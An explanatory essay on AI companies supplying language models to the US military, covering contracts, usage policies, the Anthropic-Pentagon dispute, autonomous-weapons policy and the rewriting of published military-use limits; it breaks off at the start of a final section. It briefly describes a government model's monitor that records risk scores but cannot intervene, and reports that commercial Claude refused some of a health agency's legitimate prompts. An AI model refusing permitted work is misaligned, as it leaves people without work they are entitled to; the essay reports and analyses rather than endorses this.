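# AI companies and military customers: what happens to safety commitments when armed forces buy the models

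## How AI companies set rules for use, and how armed forces buy their models

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to four American AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) capped each contract at $200 million. Anthropic barred military users from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In March 2026 the department excluded Anthropic from sensitive systems as a supply-chain risk, saying it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. A federal judge held the exclusion unlawful that August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross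 Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

All four companies build large language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text. The models answer questions and write code, and with access to other software they can carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies that make the most capable ones are often called frontier AI companies. They sell much the same product to students, banks and ministries, and they publish rules about what nobody may do with it. An army is an unusual customer for such rules, because force is part of its lawful work and because it runs much of its software on networks that outsiders cannot enter. (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War. It is the same institution.)

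### Where a safety commitment can sit

A company can put a commitment to prevent harm in its public principles, its usage policy, the model's training, or safeguards that run alongside the model. These options differ a good deal in who can change the commitment and who can check whether it is being kept.

Public principles state a company's purpose and the limits it sets. In a January 2026 essay, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. A company's leaders write these principles and can change them at any time. Changes are easy to spot because the text is public, but breaches are much harder to detect because they would happen inside the company or on a customer's network. Principles also do not bind customers, who have not signed them.

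A usage policy turns a company's principles into obligations for its customers. The company can change its published policy on its own, but once the policy is part of a contract, both sides have to agree to any change, and a large customer can negotiate its own version. As of January 2026, the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that this policy was a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. The department was therefore in the best position to check its own compliance.

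Training shapes what a model does whether or not anyone has read the policy. Developers use "alignment" techniques to make a model follow human values and intentions more reliably, which also leads it to decline some requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing the behaviour they aim for. Normally, only the developer can change a closed model's training. A Claude model already in use stays as it is, so changing the training means training a new model to replace it. A developer can also train a separate version for state customers, such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users.

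The buyer can test the effects of a model's training. Before a new Claude model goes into military operation, cloud providers and the department run security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Outside researchers can put similar questions to the commercial Claude, but their results may not carry over to a government model that they cannot use. Training is imperfect in any version, and models sometimes give answers their developers did not intend.

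Safeguards are separate measures that monitor the traffic between user and model. On commercial Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and in some cases intervene. On Claude Gov, the court found only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or alter the model's behaviour. Whoever runs the computers controls the safeguards in practice. A company that serves a model from its own machines can tighten a filter without retraining the model, but on a classified network it needs the operator's cooperation.

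The choice of version can matter a great deal, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous pathogens look alike whoever types them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to loosen the model's restrictions for the agency's work, and did not have to amend any public principle to do so.

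Government policy now directly affects the technical layers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. The same sentence covers material changes made "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", but it is unclear whether that qualification applies to the whole list or only to changes. If it applies only to changes, a vendor could not keep a remote block even with the government's consent. On either reading, a safeguard that the vendor alone controls is hard to reconcile with the policy.

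### How armed forces buy a model

Armed forces traditionally buy equipment by writing a detailed requirement, inviting bids and signing a long contract under standard procurement regulations. That process suits ships better than software that a developer replaces every few months. US law therefore also allows "other transaction" agreements, under which the Pentagon can pay a firm to develop and test a prototype outside most of the ordinary rules. If the prototype succeeds and the department held a competition at the start, the department can move to production without holding another. Anthropic announced its July 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement of this type. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department had not promised to spend it. In these agreements, the two sides negotiate many terms that regulation would otherwise fix, so they can include a company's usage policy or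 a clause that overrides it.

Much military use of these models comes through a prime contractor rather than a direct agreement with the AI company. The prime contractor holds the government contract and brings in other firms' products as subcontracts or components. Palantir, a data-analysis company, brought in Claude this way. CDAO listed several such routes when it announced the 2025 awards: an Army workspace for language models run on Ask Sage's software, the department's data platform Advana, and Maven Smart System, which the military uses in operations.

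This matters for a safety commitment because the usage policy has to be passed down the same chain. The department's platform partners agreed to Claude's usage policy, but an analyst using the platform may never have seen it. An AI company that suspected a violation would first have to raise it with an intermediary that wants to keep its government customer. Being a subcontractor doesn't protect the AI company from the government either. The White House memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

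Military buyers also require security permissions. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for government use, and the Pentagon adds its own "impact levels" based on how sensitive the data are. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and clearance for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top certifications for information that is sensitive but not classified. For classified work, the firm also needs a facility clearance, and the people who handle the material need personal clearances. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It had its two limits on use in place at the time, which is one reason the court doubted that the limits had ever looked like a security threat.

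Clearance makes a company eligible to supply a classified network but does not entitle its staff to watch what happens there. Reporters and independent testers have even less access. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June 2026 memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command and not with external regulators. The government has a serious argument for this, which is that commanders answer to elected civilians and a software vendor does not. But the arrangement also means that outsiders who want to know whether a limit held in practice will usually have to rely on the institution it was meant to bind.

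### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

One of Anthropic's two limits concerned autonomous weapons, on which the Pentagon has had its own policy since 2012. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, chooses and attacks targets without needing further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Other governments and campaigners use different definitions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on one.

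The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons with autonomous functions must go through realistic testing, and most fully autonomous ones need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions from this approval include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attack, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people.

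US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a requirement for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, which the policy does not contain. The policy calls for "appropriate" human judgement but does not formally define the word. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this flexibility, arguing that the directive could help the development of such weapons when it ought to control it. As of July 2026 there were no public reports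 that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the department had not said outright that it had none.

These terms from the January 2023 text may not last. The White House ordered a revision within 90 days of 5 June 2026, followed by yearly reviews. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill with fairly specific rules and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It is not certain that the rules will pass.

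Anthropic's policy prohibited powering autonomous weapons, which the directive permits after review, so an AI company's promise to follow existing law and policy is weaker than a promise not to power such weapons. The directive applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A language model that sorts intelligence and proposes targets to a human planner may influence who dies without being, on its own, a weapon under the directive. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that help commanders plan attacks.

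### Three meanings of "safety"

Companies and officials both say that they want AI to be safe, and they are frequently talking about different things.

In AI companies' public statements, safety usually means preventing catastrophe or misuse. The companies worry that a model will help someone build a weapon or repress a population, or will itself act against human intentions. Amodei's warning about "AI-enabled totalitarianism" is an example. A surveillance system that works perfectly could still be unsafe in this sense, because the better it worked, the more dangerous it would be.

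Engineers also use "safety" to mean the reliability of a tool. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and also asks for robustness and controllability. Directive 3000.09 largely treats safety in this sense, requiring testing and a way for operators to switch systems off. The company and the military can agree on this kind of safety, since no commander wants a weapon that picks the wrong target. Part of Anthropic's case against lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A better model could in principle remove that objection. It would not resolve the company's objection to mass surveillance, which rested mainly on what AI makes possible under laws written before it existed.

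The military uses "safety" in a third sense, to mean the protection of a nation and its troops. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic, he said that its terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". On this view, a refusal during an operation is a hazard, and so is a supplier that can withdraw.

The same feature can thus count as both safe and unsafe. If a model declines to help plan a strike, someone worried about misuse may see a safeguard working. A test engineer will want to know whether the refusal was in the specification, and the unit waiting for the plan may be in more danger because of it. These views don't contradict each other, because each uses a different meaning of "safe", but a company can switch between those meanings without changing its public language.

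### Defence contractors and dual-use firms

People in procurement usually call any company with a Pentagon contract a defence contractor. To compare how firms behave, it is more useful to look at how much each depends on a state buyer and how much control it has over the end use of its products.

A defence contractor, in this narrower sense, earns most of its income from governments and has little say over how its products are used after delivery. For example, a manufacturer of loitering munitions (drones that circle and then dive on a target) has few civilian customers, and the armed forces decide where to use the munitions. A dual-use firm sells products with both civilian and military uses and sets conditions of use for its buyers generally. Because it can survive without the military customer, it can afford to refuse a sale, at least in theory.

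Frontier AI companies began with a dual-use firm's independence from military buyers and control over end use. An agreement worth at most $200 million over two years does not make a company with a large civilian business dependent on the Pentagon. But Claude Gov came with a contractual limit that Anthropic could not monitor or enforce, so after delivery the company had little more control than an arms manufacturer, though it was still as independent of the buyer as a consumer software company. Revenue from military sales can also understate a firm's dependence on the state, because the state can put pressure on it through its civilian customers, many of whom have government contracts of their own. Hegseth's announcement also told every company doing business with the US military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, although the court found that he had no authority to do this.

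## How the published rules on military use were rewritten

Between January 2024 and November 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta loosened their published limits on military use. Each used one or more of four methods: replacing a ban on a field of work with a ban on a kind of harm, deleting categories of forbidden products, adding exceptions for approved customers, or deferring to the law. xAI had no such limit because its terms never singled out armed forces.

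### OpenAI: from "military and warfare" to "harm"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. In the rewritten policy, OpenAI removed the reference to the military and told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example.

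OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) set out both wordings. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for 10 January 2024, but it mentions only an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", so a customer would have had to compare the two versions to learn that the military ban was gone.

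After OpenAI changed its rule on 10 January, a use was no longer barred for being military, only for causing harm. An army could now use ChatGPT to sort its procurement orders, which the old rule could have barred. It was less clear whether the army could use it to plan fuel deliveries for an offensive. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" so long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command and control systems around it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the harm rule covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property.

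Felix gave two reasons for the rewrite. The first was readability, because ordinary people could now build their own versions of ChatGPT and "Don't harm others" is easy to remember. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work. It was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Verdict reported that the company said it "was not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed such work.

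The old wording was ambiguous. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. This could have meant that OpenAI banned only dangerous military work, in which case it could have helped DARPA all along, or that it considered all military work dangerous. A company might reasonably want to clarify this, but OpenAI did so by removing the phrase, which allowed far more than the DARPA project needed.

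Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much of warfare is lawful, and that language models make errors that could add to civilian casualties. The Independent's *OpenAI* quoted another line from the rewrite, in which the company told users they should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit".

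It is unclear how much the old ban had restricted military use, so deleting it may have had less practical effect than the change in wording suggests. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon. Custom bots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

### Google: the deleted list

Google wrote its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In announcing them, Google named four kinds of AI that it would "not design or deploy":

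- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. They never banned military work, and in the same post Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a later version of the page, Google added that "this list may evolve" with experience.

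On 4 February 2025 Google removed the four-item list from its AI principles. *Our AI Principles* now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Two of the old items survive in a softer form. The item on overall harm has become a commitment to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". In 2018 the item on international law ruled out any technology whose purpose broke principles of international law and human rights. It has become a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, which should align the company's work with those principles as well as with user goals and social responsibility.

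Nothing in Google's new rules replaces the bans on weapons and surveillance. The weapons ban was also the easiest item for an outsider to check, because most people can recognise a weapon, but only Google knows how it weighs benefits against risks.

Google announced the change to its principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post largely about its annual report on responsible AI. The post introduced the three new headings but did not mention the list they replaced. Bloomberg's reporters found the deletion by looking at screenshots of the old page. When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

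In that post, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". It did not say that the 2018 rules were unclear. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a motive.

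The 2025 text was still in force a year later, when Google (2026) described its work as guided by the updated principles. By then the company was moving into classified military work under an agreement that covers any lawful government purpose. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relayed a BBC report in which a Google spokesperson said that the company checks public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policy and its AI principles. The check against the principles now does little to restrict military contracts, because the principles do not name any use that such a contract would have to exclude.

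Alex Turner, a researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after trying to stop the Pentagon agreement. In his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, insisted after the signing that Google's principles "haven't changed". That is true only since February 2025, when Google rewrote its 2018 principles.

### Exceptions for approved customers

A company can also leave a public rule unchanged but exempt certain customers from it. Anthropic publicly announced such a policy in June 2024, saying it wanted to enable beneficial work by carefully chosen government agencies. It could agree on different restrictions with these agencies, to suit their missions and legal powers, if it judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Its main example was foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to uncover human trafficking or give warning of an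 attack. Anthropic said its bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations would remain.

But the public could learn little from the page about what any particular agency could do. The two limits that Anthropic kept for the Pentagon in January 2026 were much narrower than the bans it had listed in 2024, even if the company could say that the offensive cyber operations it now allowed were not "malicious". Much of what outsiders know about the narrowing comes from the later dispute and the lawsuit.

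Meta's exception was larger because its general rule was stricter. The company releases its Llama models for anyone to download, under an acceptable use policy that prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 it announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama anyway. Meta argued that the United States needed American open models, rather than Chinese ones, to become the world standard. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model without permission.

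Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added several more European and Asian allies, along with NATO and EU institutions. The ban on military use stayed in the licence terms, including those for Llama 4 in 2025, but it does not apply to customers Meta has exempted. It may have little effect on others, since a hostile army can download the model and run it on its own computers.

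OpenAI deleted its military ban in 2024 and later also adopted a system of approvals. Its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October that year, prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 extended this requirement to law enforcement. It also allowed the company to grant partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", which it did not list.

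For an ordinary customer, these rules are stricter than those of January 2024. They explicitly prohibit the development, procurement and use of conventional weapons, and an army unit can no longer simply open an account and start work on a national security task. Automated high-stakes actions in national security also need human review. But OpenAI may lift some of the general restrictions for an approved partner, under written terms that the public might never see. OpenAI says every customer must still follow a separate document on national security, whatever the exception.

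### Deferring to the law

OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* on 8 July 2026. The company says the document came out of staff listening sessions and advice from David Kris, an outside national security expert. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade legal obligations and oversight. Beyond those limits, it leaves many hard choices to governments. It says that some ways of protecting people involve force or intrusions on privacy, and that where a government answers to its public and acts within the rule of law, "those decisions belong to them".

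OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance depends partly on legal authority. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", so a programme that a statute authorised and constrained in some way would seem to fall outside that wording, however many people it covered. Other parts of the definition do not depend on legal authority in this way. OpenAI also rules out retaliating against people for exercising their rights, fabricating evidence, and using inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage identifiable people.

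OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons changed in a similar way. When the company announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, one of its red lines was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The July principles rule out systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". OpenAI explains that a person need not approve every action. People could decide beforehand what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long.

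A weapon that picks its own targets within such bounds is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The February red line, read literally, prohibits such a weapon, but the July text could allow it. OpenAI calls the two consistent, which could be true only if the red line had an unstated qualification from the beginning. The July wording closely resembles Directive 3000.09, including its use of the undefined word "appropriate".

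The principles don't rule out targeting or offensive military operations either, though systems that automate much of the targeting process face "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI still listed "military and warfare" among its prohibited activities in January 2024. It openly describes the new principles as "an evolution in our approach", and attributes the change to new AI capabilities, better safeguards and a different threat environment. In one way the document is more useful than the old ban, because it shows readers which military uses OpenAI will consider. OpenAI also requires human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and recognises that people checking a model's output may defer to it or lack the time to assess it.

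xAI has relied on the law from the start. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told users to obey the law, and prohibited gravely harming human life and developing weapons of mass destruction. Someone could argue that the first of these prohibitions covers planning an air strike. But xAI did not mention armed forces, and when it signed its Pentagon agreement in July 2025 it had no military ban to remove.

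### The limits side by side

The table gives the position in late 2026 for OpenAI and Google. The other rows carry the date of the latest terms described above.

| Company | Date of change | Former limit | Present limit | What remains forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024; October 2025; July and November 2026 | No "military and warfare" use | National security use needs OpenAI's approval, which can come with exceptions | For general users, weapons work. For all customers, mass domestic surveillance, use of force without "appropriate" human judgement, and evasion of law or oversight |
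| Google | February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks, with "appropriate" human oversight | No specific use named in the principles. Product terms prohibit illegal use |
| Anthropic | June 2024, then by contract | One set of bans for all customers, including weapons and domestic surveillance | Same bans for commercial customers; negotiated terms for selected agencies | For the Pentagon, as of January 2026, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
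| Meta | November 2024; widened by September 2025 | No military, warfare or espionage use of Llama | Same ban, with exemptions for the US, named allies and their contractors | Military use by anyone without an exemption |
| xAI | No change to a military clause | None specific to armed forces | General duty to obey the law (January 2025) | Gravely harming human life; weapons of mass destruction |

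### Clearer rules or a path to contracts?

The companies' defenders can say that the old rules were too broad to apply sensibly, while critics suspect that the rules hindered sales.

OpenAI's edit of January 2024 is the easiest to defend as a clarification. A ban on "military" use might have covered an army hospital's records, and it was unclear whether the ban covered the DARPA project, which was defensive work. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions for medicine and cyber defence. Google had done much the same six years earlier, when it promised not to build weapons and listed the military work it would continue to do.

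Clarification cannot explain Google's own revision, because its 2018 principles already permitted cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare. Google did not have to delete anything to continue that work. A better argument, which Google's announcement did not make, is that the old ban was hard to apply to general models. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and it is hard to say what the principal purpose of a model like Gemini is, though it certainly isn't injury. On that view, Google could have sold Gemini to the Pentagon under the 2018 rules, at least for general use, but the words "or implementation" would have counted against a version adapted for targeting. Google did say in 2025 that it would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology.

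The dates fit the critics' account fairly well. The Pentagon awarded the contracts in July 2025, 18 months after OpenAI deleted its ban, 13 months after Anthropic introduced its exceptions and five months after Google revised its rules. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". OpenAI could hardly have agreed to that while it still prohibited "military and warfare" uses. Meta fits the account most clearly, since it announced its exception and the contractors that would use it on the same day.

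Dates can't prove intent, and 18 months is a long time to prepare for one contract. OpenAI's 2024 explanation is better evidence. Felix said the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions", meaning discussions about national security work. The company was giving both explanations, and they are compatible because a rule can be unclear and also get in the way of a sale. It is more useful to compare how far each company's edit went beyond what the unclear cases required. OpenAI's edit went well beyond defensive software. Google removed two bans that had never covered the harmless military work. Anthropic kept its published exception close to its example of intelligence analysis and made its larger concessions in the contract.

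By 2026 the order of events had changed, and OpenAI revised its rules after making an agreement for classified military networks. It reportedly finalised the agreement on 27 February, published its national security principles in July, and added them to its usage policy only in November. In March, that policy banned weapons and required the company's approval for national security work.

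## How the companies justify military work, and how the meaning of safety shifts

As the companies loosened their rules, their leaders also had to explain why a business that warns of catastrophe should supply an army. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly relied on four arguments: democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, elected governments should decide on the use of force, a careful supplier is better than a careless one, and better tools protect soldiers and civilians.

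### Keeping democracies ahead

The longest version of the first argument comes from Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which he also called for red lines. It goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI could let an authoritarian government control its own people, and perhaps conquer other countries, in a way that nobody could reverse.
2. Only a country with comparably powerful AI could defend itself.
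3. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader may keep pulling further ahead.
4. Democracies therefore need the best AI, and so do their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Amodei considers two alternatives, nuclear deterrence and countermeasures such as drone defences. He thinks deterrence might fail if AI could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also never be used, because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda may offer no clear moment for a nuclear response. Countermeasures, he says, would themselves need comparable AI, which leads back to the second premise. OpenAI makes a milder version of the argument in its July 2026 principles, warning that the balance of power could shift against democracies if authoritarian states have advanced AI and the United States and its allies don't.

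This argument has no obvious stopping point, because its second premise is a reason to match whatever a rival builds. Amodei sees the problem and proposes that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This limit works fairly well for mass domestic surveillance, since spying on your own citizens does little to repel a foreign army. It settles much less about autonomous weapons, which he accepts have legitimate uses. A month later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that AI was not yet reliable enough for them and that proper oversight did not exist. Better models could remove the first objection, and if China fielded a working drone army, the race argument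 would make the second much harder to maintain.

The fourth premise also assumes that a democracy will remain a democracy after it arms itself. Amodei is not sure of this, even though his company is a supplier. He fears having too few "fingers on the button", because AI tools need few people to run them and a government could therefore bypass the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

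Other critics doubt that there is a race of the kind Amodei describes. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the comparison with the nuclear arms race. They argue that AI is a support function rather than a weapon, and that outsiders can't easily verify what a country's software can do. Amodei could reply that the risk of China catching up is enough, because the lead would be gone by the time anyone could prove it had. That may be right, but it makes the argument very hard to test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites appeals to national security in submissions from OpenAI, Google and Amazon to the US government for its AI Action Plan, and argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival.

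Competition between AI companies also affects safety commitments unrelated to military work. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported a warning from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. In late February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk.

Amodei may still be sincere. By his account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Selling to the Pentagon is also consistent with his beliefs, but it brings in money, so it is weaker evidence of them.

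### Who should decide on force

The second argument, about legitimacy, is that decisions about killing people should rest with someone voters can remove. Voters can't remove a company's board, so the government should decide and the company should supply the tools. OpenAI says in its principles that it "is not elected", and when it published the principles, it said that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

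Amodei accepts most of this. He wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) separated "operational decision-making", which belongs to the military, from limits on "high-level usage areas". The distinction is sensible. A supplier that approved or vetoed individual strikes would be helping to run the war, while ruling out a category of use before signing is closer to setting ordinary terms of sale.

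But Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the elected government has decided rather little, and that existing law leaves large gaps on domestic surveillance with AI and on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is internal Pentagon policy, not a statute. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards privately, without oversight from Congress. A company that says it is deferring to democracy may in practice be deferring to a few officials in the department that buys its models.

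OpenAI's case for deferring to government depends on accountability, but its own *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published in August 2026, describes traditional oversight as "nearly impossible" when small teams have to review systems that work at machine speed. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks was about six months old by then. The company partly addresses the problem by supporting legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons and promising to help courts, auditors and lawmakers understand the technology. It also concedes that in some cases the legal framework may have to change before deployment is appropriate.

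Rosen's criticism also applies to Anthropic. She argues that a contract is no substitute for public rules, whoever writes it, and notes that neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Amodei explicitly supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so his appeal to democratic values supports protecting Americans from their own government but leaves foreigners with only the protections of American law.

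### The careful supplier

OpenAI could say that if it had waited for Congress, another company would have taken the work. The third argument is that the armed forces will buy frontier models from someone, and suppliers differ in how much protection they insist on, so a careful supplier does more good by signing than by staying away.

When it announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, OpenAI said the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. It accused other laboratories of weakening their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The court later found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, which supports OpenAI on this point, at least about Anthropic. OpenAI also said it had stayed out of classified work until its own safeguards were ready. In an earlier statement on national security, OpenAI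 (2024) had already said it wanted to help set norms for military use "with transparency and care".

The premises are in tension. If the Pentagon can easily find another company, a careful supplier has little power to insist on anything. If it can't, refusing would matter a great deal, and "someone else will do it" is no longer a good excuse. OpenAI's best reply is that suppliers could all insist on the same terms. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory, which would leave less room for a laxer competitor if the other laboratories also insisted on them.

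The evidence so far is mixed on whether careful suppliers have influence. Anthropic's two limits lasted until the department wanted them removed, and then a rival signed an agreement for classified work. Amodei says the department also did not accept Anthropic's offer of joint research to make autonomous weapons more reliable. On the other hand, he complained on 26 February that the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. By 2 March, OpenAI and the department had added language to their agreement that covers the deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. That is a real change on the point he had raised, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI's negotiations or Anthropic's public refusal deserves the credit. It could therefore be cited as a reason either to keep supplying the military or to refuse.

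A reputation for care is also worth money. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* argues that Anthropic gains with other customers when people see it as the moral supplier. From the right, The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* is similarly suspicious, and complains that the fight with the Pentagon distracts from the military's use of Claude. But Amodei's February statement openly lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, and presents them as achievements.

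### Better tools, fewer mistakes

The fourth argument is that supplying AI to armed forces should save the lives of soldiers and civilians, because it can give commanders better information and so help them make fewer mistakes. OpenAI said in February that it wanted "the people defending the United States to have the best tools". In its July principles, the company added that AI may help decision-makers "act with greater precision, reduce error" and spot patterns sooner. Amodei applies the same reasoning when he objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, since an unreliable tool endangers troops and civilians.

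Khlaaf and Myers West think the record suggests the opposite. Drawing on press investigations, they describe how the Israeli military used general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, even though such models were known to be weak in Arabic. The output could then feed into other systems that recommended targets. In another case, an algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but ignored phones that were switched off and children without phones. Errors at one stage carry over into the next, so even fairly good tools can produce a bad target when used in sequence.

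These cases show that the benefit is not automatic. They don't show that civilians would have been safer without the software, because human translators and analysts make mistakes too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that comparison. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that engineers should hold it to a fixed limit on acceptable risk, as they would a reactor. I find it hard to see why human performance should be wholly irrelevant

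 when the realistic alternative to a translation model is an overworked translator. Their demand for evidence is fair, though. Neither OpenAI's principles nor Amodei's statement gives any figure for errors avoided or lives saved. Precision is also different from restraint, since an army that can find targets faster may decide to strike more of them.

### The same words in different texts

Companies seldom publish the sales material they send to procurement officers, so the closest public substitute is usually an announcement about a government product. In these announcements, companies use some familiar words differently than they do when addressing the general public.

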